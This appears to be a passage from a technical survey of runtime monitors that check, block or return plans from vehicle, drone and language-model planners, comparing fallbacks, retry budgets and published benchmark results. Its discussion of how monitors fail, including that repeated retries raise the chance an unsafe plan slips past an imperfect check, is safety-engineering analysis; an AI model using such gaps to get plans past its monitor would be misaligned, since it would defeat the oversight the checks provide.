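### What a monitor can enforce by halting or editing

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it just before it breaks a rule. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor terminates the program the next time it tries to send a message.

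Such a monitor knows what has happened so far but not what will happen next, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that no later action can repair once a run has broken them. If $P(\sigma)$ means that the run $\sigma$ obeys the rule, then

$$\neg P(\sigma)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{some finite beginning of } \sigma \text{ has no continuation } \tau \text{ with } P(\tau).$$

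The rule about messages fits this definition because nobody can unsend a message. A rule that every program must eventually write an entry in an audit log does not fit, because a program that hasn't written the entry can still do so later. If a halting monitor allows the program's first action, the program may never write the entry, but if the monitor terminates the program, it may stop one that was about to comply.

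Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce the audit rule if it may also suppress the program's actions and insert others. The monitor holds back each action while reporting to the program that it succeeded, then releases the whole sequence once the program writes its audit entry. If the program never writes the entry, the held actions never take effect outside the monitor, so the rule still holds. Such monitors, called edit automata, can enforce essentially every safety property that halting can, along with many rules that a run may break temporarily before satisfying, such as those for database transactions.

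This method only works for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample, since a monitor cannot hold back a message and also show the program the reply. Steering commands cannot wait either, so a result in an earlier report, *Edit Automata* (2003), is more relevant to vehicles. If the monitor has to pass on each valid action before it considers the next one, and the program may attempt actions in any order, editing enforces exactly the same rules as halting. Editing still benefits a vehicle by letting it carry on under control after a rejection.

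### Why halting is not neutral for a vehicle

A terminated program takes no further actions, and in Schneider's model that is always acceptable. But if a car's software halts while the car is moving at 20 m/s, the car still travels about 20 metres in the next second. Schneider saw a version of this problem in a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. The rule is a safety property, but halting the program cannot enforce it because time keeps passing.

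*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It cannot enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within three time units by halting the system, because a clock tick breaks the rule and the monitor cannot prevent it. Similarly, a monitor cannot stop a car from approaching an obstacle just by rejecting its plan.

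Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) therefore rule out both halting and delay for control software that runs in fixed cycles, in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*. Their enforcer passes on an acceptable output unchanged and replaces an unacceptable one within the same cycle. This requires at least one acceptable output in every situation the system can reach, so a vehicle's enforcer must act before the time-to-react has passed.

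*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) extends editing to the time between a controller's cycles. In its example, a car with faulty cruise control starts 95 metres behind a vehicle travelling at a steady 13.9 m/s. Without an enforcer, the gap eventually falls below the required 10 metres. The enforcer delays the first acceleration command by 0.29 seconds and later suppresses another. At 5.22 seconds it inserts a command to hold speed, and at 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to slow down. Both insertions fall between the controller's one-second cycles, when there is no incoming command to edit.

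The enforcer in this example is much stricter than the 10-metre rule requires. It allows acceleration only when the gap is over 100 metres, so it delays the first command even though the car is still slower than the vehicle ahead.

### A stored plan, a stop or another planner's proposal

When a monitor rejects a whole trajectory, the system usually runs the last verified plan, an emergency stop or another planner's trajectory instead.

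The last verified plan has the strongest guarantee because it already includes a checked stop. But if every new plan fails, the car comes to a standstill even if the road ahead has cleared.

An emergency stop needs no earlier plan and can be simple enough to work when most of the other software has failed, but that simplicity can cause problems. For example, if a car on a bend with a radius of 100 metres brakes in a straight line from 15 m/s at 8 m/s², it travels 14 metres and ends up about a metre outside its intended path. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, that can put it over the line.

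After a rejection, a proposal from a second planner can keep the car moving towards its destination. The second planner has to run alongside the first, or its proposal may arrive too late. It helps only if the two planners tend to fail at different moments, and it doesn't protect against errors in the monitor's own scene model.

A designer can combine these options by trying the other planner first, then the stored plan, and braking only if neither is available.

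### SOTER: handing control back after a rejection

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied the Simplex idea to a surveillance drone's software. It is a programming framework that pairs an untrusted component with a safe one and generates a decision module to switch between them. Unlike many earlier designs, it also specifies when the untrusted component may take over again.

The decision module runs once every $\Delta$ seconds. If $s$ is the drone's current state and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ the set of safe states, it switches to the safe component when

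$$\mathrm{Reach}(s,*,2\Delta)\not\subseteq\phi_{\text{safe}}.$$

The left side is the drone's reachable set over the next $2\Delta$, and the star means the calculation allows any control action. The module checks two periods ahead because it will not run again for one period, and the safe component then needs time to act. With the 150-millisecond period in one of the code examples, it checks 300 milliseconds ahead. A drone flying at a steady 5 m/s covers 1.5 metres in that time.

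The untrusted component gets control back once the drone is in a smaller set of states from which no action could make it unsafe within $2\Delta$. As with FaSTrack, the calculation treats the untrusted component as a black box, so it is more conservative.

The SOTER paper tests its design on a standard path-search algorithm from a third-party library, with added bugs that made some of its plans run into obstacles. A SOTER module wrapped around this planner was meant to keep colliding plans from reaching the drone. The paper gives no separate results for the faulty planner, so its numerical evidence concerns the flight controller and the complete system.

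In the flight-controller test, the drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly a short course using only the untrusted controller, which could cause collisions. It took 24 seconds using only the safe controller and 14 seconds when SOTER switched between them. Handing control back to the untrusted controller therefore recovered most of the lost time.

The complete system flew for 104 simulated hours and about 1,500 kilometres. Safe components took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the safe component in time. If the two counts don't overlap, the safe component ran too late after about a quarter of the switches. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes. Their proof assumes that the safe component runs on schedule,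 but the software in the simulations did not ensure this.

### Mosaic: two planners behind one check

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, measured what a second planner adds by combining PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, with FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some hand-written processing of its output. Both propose a trajectory at every time step. The monitor assumes other road users keep their current velocity and rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds.

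If both proposals pass, Mosaic uses a scoring function to choose between them based on safety, progress and comfort. If only one passes, the car follows it. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². This stop does not have to pass the check, and Mosaic has no stored verified plan to try first.

Le Large and colleagues ran Mosaic on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, in a version where other vehicles react to the car. Each scenario gets a score from 0 to 100, and serious safety violations reduce it to zero. They also tested versions with parts removed:

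| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Time steps with emergency braking | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 35 | 0.16% | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive* with its original check | 25 | 32 | 0.29% | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | – | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 17 | 28 | 0.14% | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's check | 15 | 23 | 0.31% | 93.37 |
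| Full Mosaic | 16 | 17 | 0.12% | 94.18 |

Collisions fell from 40 without the check to 16 with it. Le Large and colleagues attribute this 60% reduction to the check alone. However, removing the check also removes the emergency stop, because nothing is left to trigger it, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the two.

The drop from 25 collisions to 15 or 17 for the single planners also has two possible causes. Their original checks acted only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s², while Mosaic's check acts at every speed and brakes about twice as hard. Some arithmetic suggests how the two changes interact. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle at a steady speed $v$, the check first rejects its plan about two seconds away, at a distance of $2v$. The car can then stop in time if

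$$\frac{v^2}{2a}\le 2v,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v\le 4a.$$

The limit is about 16 m/s with the gentler brake and 32 m/s with the harder one. Checking at all speeds could therefore prevent many urban collisions even without harder braking, but the harder brake is necessary on faster roads. Below 5 m/s, the vehicle stops within about 3 metres with either brake, so harder braking alone would probably have changed little. Le Large and colleagues do not report a test that checked at all speeds but kept the gentler brake, which would separate the two effects.

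The second planner did not reduce collisions further, as the counts of 15, 16 and 17 are too close to show a difference. But the second planner did raise the average score, and it cut the number of scenarios scoring zero to 17, from 23 with FlowDrive* alone and 28 with PDM-Closed alone.

It also gave the car an alternative to braking at most rejections. At least one planner failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, or 197 of 166,806. In about five out of six steps with a rejection, the other planner's proposal was usable. The planners still tended to fail together. PDM-Closed failed in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%, so if their failures were independent, both would have failed in only about three steps. Some situations are hard for both planners, and an error in the shared prediction may also cause the monitor to reject both proposals.

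Adding the second planner cut the emergency braking rate from 0.31% with FlowDrive* alone to 0.12%, only slightly below the 0.14% with PDM-Closed alone.

Because Mosaic chooses afresh at every step, it sometimes switched to the weaker proposal. As a result, it scored lower than the better of its two planners in four of the 14 types of scenario, by up to 2.4 points. The benefit was larger on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios, where Mosaic averaged 54.10 and the better planner 44.05. In the ten scenarios with crashed cars in the road, each planner alone scored zero and Mosaic averaged 29.80. Mosaic must have scored above zero in at least three of the ten to reach that average, but ten scenarios are too few for a reliable estimate.

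Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 collisions that remained on nuPlan:

- Five scenarios started with the car in a collision or just before an unavoidable one.
- Another five involved false or unstable detections that the benchmark treated as real objects.
- In two, the other vehicle caused the collision but the benchmark blamed the car.
- The last four came from noisy perception and the assumption that other road users keep their current velocity.

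A better monitor might have prevented only those last four collisions. If the other twelve also occurred without the check, the number of collisions that a monitor could have prevented fell from 28 to 4, a much larger improvement than the headline figures suggest.

### When stopping is dangerous

Harder braking can move the danger to the driver behind. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, and the second driver reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs 53 metres to stop. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, so the second driver has only 45 metres and hits it. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second driver has 70 metres and stops in time. A count of at-fault collisions would probably leave out the crash in the first case because the driver behind was following too closely, so Mosaic's results may understate the danger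 of its harder braking.

Where a vehicle stops also matters. A car stopped in a traffic lane remains an obstacle after the emergency is over, and a drone has to reach the ground before its battery runs out. SOTER's battery module replaces the mission plan with a landing plan while there is still enough charge to land. To check this, it assumes the drone will use maximum power over the next two decision periods and then descend from its maximum height. The mission may resume only once the battery is above 85%.

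Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor for an Automated Vehicle*, describe a car that looks for a suitable stopping place. Before the drive, their software computes a library of trajectories that start from different states and end at different stopping positions. If the GPS fails or a path planner finds no route, the car selects a stop in three steps:

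1. It takes the trajectories from the library that match its current speed.
2. It discards any that would hit an obstacle on its map of occupied space.
3. It gives each remaining trajectory a cost based on where and when the car would stop, and follows the cheapest.

Positions outside active lanes have lower costs. If the search fails, the car brakes as quickly as possible, which Krook and colleagues acknowledge will probably leave it in an active lane. They consider this riskier than stopping at the roadside but safer than driving on with a critical fault.

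They verified the switching logic with a model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a simplified model. It proved seven requirements in 247 seconds, including that a sensor failure eventually leads to a safe stop or an emergency stop. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so the proof does not guarantee that the car stops soon enough to avoid a collision. The proof also assumes the other components work as modelled. In a simulation and a test with the real vehicle, the car stopped beside the road after a simulated GPS failure.

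This design's weakness is that the car only starts looking for a place to stop after something has gone wrong. Krook and colleagues suggest storing earlier manoeuvres to use when the search finds nothing. Kodiak AI, which develops autonomous trucks, takes a similar approach. Its planner always prepares a fallback trajectory to a controlled stop in a safe location, according to Duvallet's article *Fallback* on the company's website. A controller on a separate safety computer can follow this trajectory as soon as the truck detects a serious fault, such as a damaged sensor or a flat tyre.

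Duvallet describes simulations and track tests with deliberate faults but gives no results from them. The same planner produces both the normal and the fallback trajectory. The separate computer protects the truck if the planner stops working. But if a bug makes the planner's trajectories unsafe, the fallback may be unsafe too unless another component has checked it.

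## Returning a rejected plan for another attempt

Every substitute in the previous section had to exist before the vehicle needed it. If the monitor instead returns a rejected plan, a planner has to make a new one that suits the situation, while the vehicle keeps moving.

A planner proposes a trajectory, and the monitor accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the monitor may give a reason, and a planner proposes again. This repeats until a proposal passes. If time runs out first, a fallback takes over.

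Many monitors already run a weak version of this loop. When Pek and colleagues' monitor rejects a plan, the planner plans again in the next cycle with no information about what was wrong. Le Large and colleagues record the reason for each rejection, but their system doesn't use it to request a new plan.

### What the feedback can contain

Suppose a car plans to pull out around a parked van, and the monitor predicts that an oncoming car will be in the way. The monitor could send back any of the following:

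| Feedback | Example | What the planner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | Rejected | Try something else, without knowing what to change |
| Violated condition | Collision with a vehicle | Keep further away from vehicles everywhere |
| Condition with time and place | Collision with the oncoming car after 2.4 seconds, 21 metres ahead | Change that part of the plan |
| Added constraint | Stay out of the oncoming lane for the next 4 seconds | Search again with those positions ruled out |

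A monitor can produce all four without knowing the planner, because they depend only on the plan and the scene. But the planner must be able to use them, and many planners have no input for a written reason. A constraint is often easier to pass on, since the monitor can present it as an extra obstacle.

Robot planners have long worked with the first kind. The program that plans an arm's movements normally reports only whether it found a path, so *LLM3* (2024) added the reason for a failure, either a collision or a target out of reach, to help the next attempt.

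*MTDrive* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) sends the time and place of a violation back to the same planner, a vision-language model that writes trajectories as lists of numbers. In one training example, the proposed trajectory goes straight ahead at 6.2 m/s. The feedback identifies the point it would reach after 3.5 seconds as too close to another vehicle, and gives that vehicle's position and size. The corrected trajectory, taken from the recorded human drive, ends 21 metres ahead instead of 25, and 1.8 metres to one side.

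Li and colleagues tested the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. A version trained to make a single attempt scored 83.7. After training on corrections, the model scored 87.3 with two attempts, and 87.7 with more training material. Allowing up to six attempts, with more training to match, raised the score only to 88.1. Most of the improvement therefore came with the second attempt, although the extra training may also have improved the first attempt, whose score Li and colleagues don't report separately.

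The quality of the feedback depends on what the checker knows. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 96.2 when the checker knew how other road users would actually move, but 91.1 when it assumed they would keep a constant velocity. Only the second figure is relevant to a real car, which can't know how others will move. The checker also covers three of the five things that NAVSIM scores, so its feedback reveals part of the model's score before the model submits its final plan.

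Luo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-VLA*, measured what each part of a detailed message contributes. Their message contains a verdict with scores, a diagnosis that can include where the first violation occurs, a comparison with a good reference trajectory, and an instruction for correcting the plan. They removed one part at a time and scored the same model on NAVSIM:

| Message | Score |
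|---|---:|
| None | 88.4 |
| Complete | 93.2 |
| Without the verdict | 93.1 |
| Without the instruction | 92.9 |
| Without the diagnosis | 92.4 |
| Without the comparison | 92.1 |

The verdict adds almost nothing once the model has the other parts. The comparison adds the most, but a car on the road has no reference trajectory to compare with. Removing the comparison doesn't fully remove the reference's influence, because the instruction still contains adjustments based on it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of the 4.8-point gain would remain if the monitor had only information about what was wrong with the plan.

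### Why a planner may repeat its plan

A deterministic planner always produces the same output from the same input, so if the monitor rejects its plan without changing that input, every later attempt will produce the same plan. On the road, the input changes slightly as the car moves, but the new plan is often nearly the same as the rejected one.

A constraint prevents this by changing the problem. Dellin and Srinivasa (2016), in *A Unifying Formalism for Shortest Path Problems with Expensive Edge Evaluations*, study planners that search a network of possible movements, in which checking a movement for collisions takes much longer than finding a path. Their method starts with cheap estimates of what each movement costs and then repeats three steps:

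1. The planner finds the shortest path according to the current costs.
2. The program checks at least one unchecked movement on that path.
3. It records the true cost of that movement, which is infinite if something blocks it, and the planner searches again.

Suppose there are three separate routes, 10, 12 and 15 metres long, and an obstacle blocks the shortest. A planner told only that its plan was rejected would propose the 10-metre route again. If the blocked movement is given an infinite cost, the planner proposes the 12-metre route instead.

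Dellin and Srinivasa prove that this loop finds a path if one exists, provided the network is finite and each round checks something new. The proof gives no useful time limit for a moving vehicle, because a network can contain tens of thousands of positions. In traffic, the constraint must specify a time as well as a place, because a position that an oncoming car occupies now may be free in three seconds.

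The constraint can also be too narrow. *Multi-Modal Planning on Regrasping for Stable Manipulation* (2023) describes a robot that slides and regrips objects. When the planner marked down only the failed action, its next sequence was similar to the last one, so it also marks down similar actions, such as the same slide with a different grip. However, a broad rule may exclude an action that would have worked. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) likewise remove a failed movement from the problem before a language model plans again.

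A planner that makes random choices can produce a different plan even when the monitor rejects the first one without giving a reason. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 51% after two attempts and 99% after 13. Attempts are rarely independent, though, because a planner that has misjudged the scene will probably misjudge it again.

Each retry also gives an unsafe plan another chance to get past an imperfect monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of unsafe plans, about the rate that Marques and colleagues measured for their monitor with its statistical layer. If the planner produces only unsafe plans and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% after one attempt, 19% after two and 75% after 13. Retries may therefore need a limit even when the vehicle has plenty of time.

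### How many attempts fit before the car must brake

A car needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop from speed $v$ with braking $a$. If it has to stop within a distance $d$, it can drive $d-v^2/2a$ metres before it brakes. Each attempt takes a time $T$, including planning, checking and sending the feedback, and in that time the car covers $vT$ metres. The number of complete attempts is therefore

$$n=\left\lfloor\frac{d-\dfrac{v^2}{2a}}{vT}\right\rfloor ,$$

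where the brackets mean rounding down. A negative result means that the car can no longer stop in time.

A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop. If each attempt at a new plan takes 0.2 seconds, the car covers 3 metres per attempt. A car that must stop within 60 metres therefore has 41.25 metres to spare, enough for 13 attempts, while one that must stop within 25 metres has 6.25 metres, enough for two. If the last attempt fails, the car has to brake at once.

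The formula assumes that:

- the car holds its speed until it brakes, and the brakes then work immediately;
- the obstacle stays still, and the monitor knows its distance and the available grip exactly;
- every attempt takes the same time;
- stopping in the lane is safe.

Small changes to these assumptions matter most at short range. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4.5 metres, which reduces the number of attempts from 13 to 12 at 60 metres and from two to none at 25 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it has time for seven attempts at 60 metres and can't stop within 25 metres.

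Attempts also vary in how long they take. When *AutoAgent0* measured its main planner on shared computers, half of the calls took less than 0.4 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 1.3 seconds. A car at 15 m/s covers about 20 metres in 1.3 seconds. The deadline should therefore depend on the car's position, and the fallback should start at the deadline even if the planner hasn't finished.

The car can gain time by slowing down while the planner works. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the start, it stops after about 56 metres, so the 60-metre case no longer has a deadline. In the 25-metre case, gentle braking leaves time for three attempts instead of two. But the car loses speed, even when the first new plan would have passed.

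Some designers avoid waiting for a new plan. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that a car may have too little time to replan even after it detects that its sensors missed something. They trained one network to score the plan and suggest a correction about 42 times a second.

### Sending the reasons to a second planner

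*AutoAgent0*, published in October 2026, directly tests feedback in simulated driving. The main planner in most of its experiments is SparseDriveV2, a learned planner that the researchers left unchanged. The reasons for a rejection go only to the separate recovery planner.

The recovery planner combines a vision-language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main tests, with ordinary code:

1. The model receives camera images, the route and the reasons for the rejection, and picks a manoeuvre from a library of 15, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left.
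2. The code generates trajectories for that manoeuvre with different speeds and distances.
3. The monitor checks them, and the car follows the highest-scoring trajectory that passes.
4. If none passes, the reasons go back to the model, and it has to pick a different kind of manoeuvre.
5. If three requests produce nothing acceptable, the car brakes. The braking itself does not have to pass the check.

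SparseDriveV2 takes over again when the manoeuvre is finished and one of its new proposals passes.

The monitor gives each trajectory a score $S$ and accepts it if $S$ is at least 0.43:

$$S=C\,D\,P\cdot\frac{5G+5E+2L}{12}.$$

$C$ is zero if the monitor predicts a collision, $D$ is zero if the plan ends off the road, and $P$ is zero if the car comes too close to a pedestrian. A zero in any of these terms rejects the plan. The other terms range from 0 to 1 and reward a safe time gap to other road users ($G$), progress ($E$) and staying near the middle of the lane ($L$).

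This check is much weaker than Pek and colleagues' set-based check. A plan that leaves too small a time gap to another vehicle can still score $7/12$, or 0.58, and pass. With SparseDriveV2, the monitor compares only the end of the trajectory with the map, so a plan that briefly crosses a pavement could also pass.

The main tests use Fail2Drive, a set of 200 simulated routes. Half contain unusual situations, and the others are ordinary versions of the same routes. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes within three minutes without a collision or another serious violation. The first four rows below add one component at a time, and the last gives the full system perfect scene data from the simulator:

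| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---:|---:|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With verification and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With refined scene data as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With feedback-driven recovery as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with perfect scene data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Over 200 routes, verification alone cut collisions from about 89 to 19. But the number of successful routes fell from about 127 to 120, because many cars that would have crashed stopped and never moved again.

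The system refines the scene data by comparing camera and lidar data to find objects that the detector missed or falsely reported, and it can query the language model about doubtful ones. This refinement cut collisions to about 10 and raised successes to 148. The 14-point gain in success was larger than the 9.4 points that recovery added afterwards.

Recovery led to roughly 19 more successful routes than braking, but also roughly 19 more collisions, because a car that tries to pass an obstacle takes more risks than one that waits behind it. The benchmark's driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other violations, rose from 76.0 to 80.0, so recovery was better by that measure. A safety engineer might still prefer braking, depending on how serious the collisions were, which the published counts do not show.

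The full system also helped two other planners. Success rose from 32.0% to 69.0% with UniAD, a weak planner on these routes, and from 85.0% to 90.3% with BridgeDrive, a strong one. The monitor and recovery planner could therefore work with different main planners, but success still depended on which one was used.

### How much the feedback adds

The gain from recovery could come from the library of manoeuvres, the language model's choices, the repeated attempts or the feedback. *AutoAgent0* tests these separately, with the same refined scene data throughout:

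| Response when every proposal fails | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Choose a manoeuvre at random | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Let the language model choose | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Also search over speeds and distances | 77.3% | 0.200 |
| Also allow three requests, without feedback | 77.3% | 0.125 |
| Also allow three requests, with feedback | 83.4% | 0.145 |

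Random manoeuvres were worse than braking on both measures. Letting the language model choose helped a little, but allowing it three requests with the same input did not raise the success rate further. The model seems to have behaved much like the deterministic planner, running into the same problems on repeated attempts. Adding feedback under the same three-request limit raised the success rate by 6.1 points, or about 12 routes.

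However, unlike the version without feedback, the version with it receives the reasons for the rejection and is also barred from choosing the same kind of manoeuvre again. That restriction might have produced much of the gain without the reasons, and *AutoAgent0* does not test this. The result is good evidence for changing the problem between attempts, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves helped.

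The collision rates are harder to interpret. The version with feedback had about four more collisions over 200 routes than the one without. That difference could easily be chance, since searching over speeds and distances added about 15 collisions and allowing three requests removed them again, with no obvious explanation for either change.

How well feedback works also depends on the recovery planner's understanding of the scene. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, success fell to 80.5% and collisions rose to 0.210 per route. On one blocked road, Qwen made the car creep forward, swerve left and creep again because it had misread the other vehicle's movement. The car hit something and ran out of time. When Opus 5 failed to pass on the right, it reversed the car to make room, tried the right again and got through.

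Even with feedback, a stricter monitor leaves more cars stationary. On a sample of 34 routes, raising the pass mark from 0.43 to 0.60 reduced collisions from two to one but increased timeouts from two to eight. At 0.84 there were no collisions and 12 timeouts. The recovery planner can only help if it finds a plan that the monitor will accept.

### Braking rules and trajectory optimizers on the same routes

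*AutoAgent0* also compares its system with six other ways to supervise SparseDriveV2. The researchers set aside 40 routes to calibrate one of the methods, so the comparison covers the other 160, each driven once.

| Method | What it does | Successful routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | Nothing | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Safe-distance rule (RSS) | Brakes when the car is too close to something | 55.6% | 69.5 |
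| Speed optimizer | Adjusts speed along the planned path | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Speed and steering optimizer | Can also leave the planned path | 56.3% | 62.7 |
| Uncertainty monitor | Slows down when the planner's own scores show no clear favourite | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| AESOP | Uses a language model to choose between driving on and stopping | 48.8% | 51.0 |
| AESOP with the manoeuvre library | Can choose a manoeuvre as well | 61.3% | 62.6 |
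| Full system | Returns rejected plans to the recovery planner | 83.8% | 80.7 |

All six alternatives completed fewer routes than SparseDriveV2 on its own. The safe-distance rule, speed optimizer and uncertainty monitor still raised the driving score slightly, which suggests that they prevented some serious violations but left more cars stuck. The comparison includes no collision counts to confirm this.

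AESOP with the manoeuvre library completed 98 routes and SparseDriveV2 completed 102, a difference too small to rank them with only one run per route. The full system completed 134, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The alternatives had the same basic scene data, since every method used the same detector, including the modules that the researchers had added for pedestrians and stationary obstacles. *AutoAgent0* does not say whether the alternatives also received the language model's corrections to doubtful detections. If they did not, that could account for part of the gap, because refined scene data made a 14-point difference in the earlier test.

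The rules for intervening treated the full system and the alternatives less equally. An alternative's correction replaced SparseDriveV2's trajectory only if it passed the check and had a higher score, whereas the full system's own emergency braking does not need a higher score. The score rewards progress, which puts braking at a disadvantage. A plan to remain stationary scores $7/12$, the same as a plan that makes full progress but leaves too small a gap to another vehicle, so the stationary plan would not replace it and the car would drive on. In one scenario with animals crossing the road, the safe-distance rule required braking, but SparseDriveV2's trajectory had the higher score, so the car carried on and later hit the animals.

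AESOP had two further disadvantages. It used Qwen instead of Opus 5, but the weaker model probably explains only a little of the difference, because the full system still achieved 80.5% with Qwen on all 200 routes. AESOP also had to plan for a reasoning delay of up to one second of simulated time, whereas the simulation paused while the full system's recovery planner worked.

These results show that braking alone does poorly on routes where the car has to get around something. The safe-distance rule and the optimizers might not do as badly if their corrections took effect whenever they detected danger. A fairer test would let each method override SparseDriveV2 directly and report collisions alongside successful routes.

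### The cost of waiting for an answer

In separate measurements, Opus 5 typically took 4.7 seconds to answer a recovery request. At 15 m/s, a car travels about 70 metres in that time and needs another 19 metres to stop, so one attempt requires about 89 metres of clear road. Three requests would require about 230 metres, not counting the time to generate and check trajectories. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results do not demonstrate protection during a real delay this long.

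The delay matters less once the car has stopped. If it is waiting behind roadworks, a five-second answer only makes it wait five seconds longer. The largest gain in success, 40 percentage points, came in a group of scenarios that includes blocked roads, and much of that gain would probably remain with a real delay. But a car approaching an animal crossing the road would have to brake before the answer arrived. A practical version could therefore start braking immediately and use the language model to find a way onward, but the experiments do not test how well this would work in moving traffic.

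Luo and colleagues avoid the delay by using the loop only during training. When their model proposes a trajectory that scores badly, a copy of the model receives the detailed message and shows how to change the plan. Training then makes the original model more likely to produce the corrected plan without the message. Its single-attempt score rose from 88.4 to 91.5, about two-thirds of the gain it had achieved with the message.

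Ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score, reached 91.2. The messages therefore made little difference to the final result, but they cut training time from 33.4 to 2.4 hours per 10,000 examples. A model trained this way still makes some unsafe plans, so the car needs another way to respond when a monitor rejects one on the road.

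## Returning plans to language-model planners

A language model can plan in words or code as well as in coordinates. To cancel an airline booking, for example, it might look up the reservation, check that the passenger has not flown yet, cancel the booking and issue a refund. Each step is a tool call, a request to another program. A monitor can check the whole sequence before the first call. If the monitor rejects the plan, it can return the plan to the model, run something else instead or alter the plan, as it can in a car.

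Retries are most useful before the agent's first call, when waiting usually does little harm. A booking stays the same while the model tries again, whereas a moving car gets closer to the obstacle with every attempt. Waiting becomes riskier once the agent has started to act. If it has cancelled a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight.

### How much criticism adds to trying again

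*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loop in which a language model generates a candidate plan and separate checkers, called critics, test it. Some critics test hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Others assess style and may be language models themselves. If a critic finds a problem, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model generates another plan. People help write the rules for each domain but take no part in the retries.

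A critic can send back a bare refusal, one error, every error or a suggested replacement for part of the plan. In each case, the loop outputs a plan only if it satisfies all the hard critics, so the plan's correctness depends on them and not on the model. The model still has to guess a plan that passes. Within 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a standard test about restacking blocks, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with the actions and objects renamed.

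Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how much the critic's message matters. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a reliable critic. For comparison, they repeated the original question, without mentioning earlier attempts, until an answer passed or they reached a limit of 15 or 25 tries.

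| Problem | One attempt | Refusal only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic puzzle (Game of 24) | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. That fits three of the four rows, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised success by 27 points over rejecting the plan without explanation, and by 19 points over 15 fresh attempts. The same kind of message had no effect in Mystery Blocksworld, although the underlying puzzle is identical. Detailed criticism seems to help only if the model can understand it.

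The checker's reliability mattered more than the wording of its feedback. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, its success at graph colouring fell from 16% to 2%, and in a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

Later work clarifies when a detailed message is worth sending. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives an example from a text adventure. A model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command failed. The validator returned the plan with the position of the failed command and a list of commands that were possible there, and the model's next plan reached the goal. The paper calls this repair, although the model wrote the new plan, not the validator.

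*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) compared four strategies for planning in physical systems with several components. Simple feedback had the second-lowest success rate, ahead of only planning without a second attempt. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) used precise error messages to increase the share of workable Blocksworld plans by up to 14.5%. It compared this feedback with no feedback, so the extra attempts may account for part of the gain.

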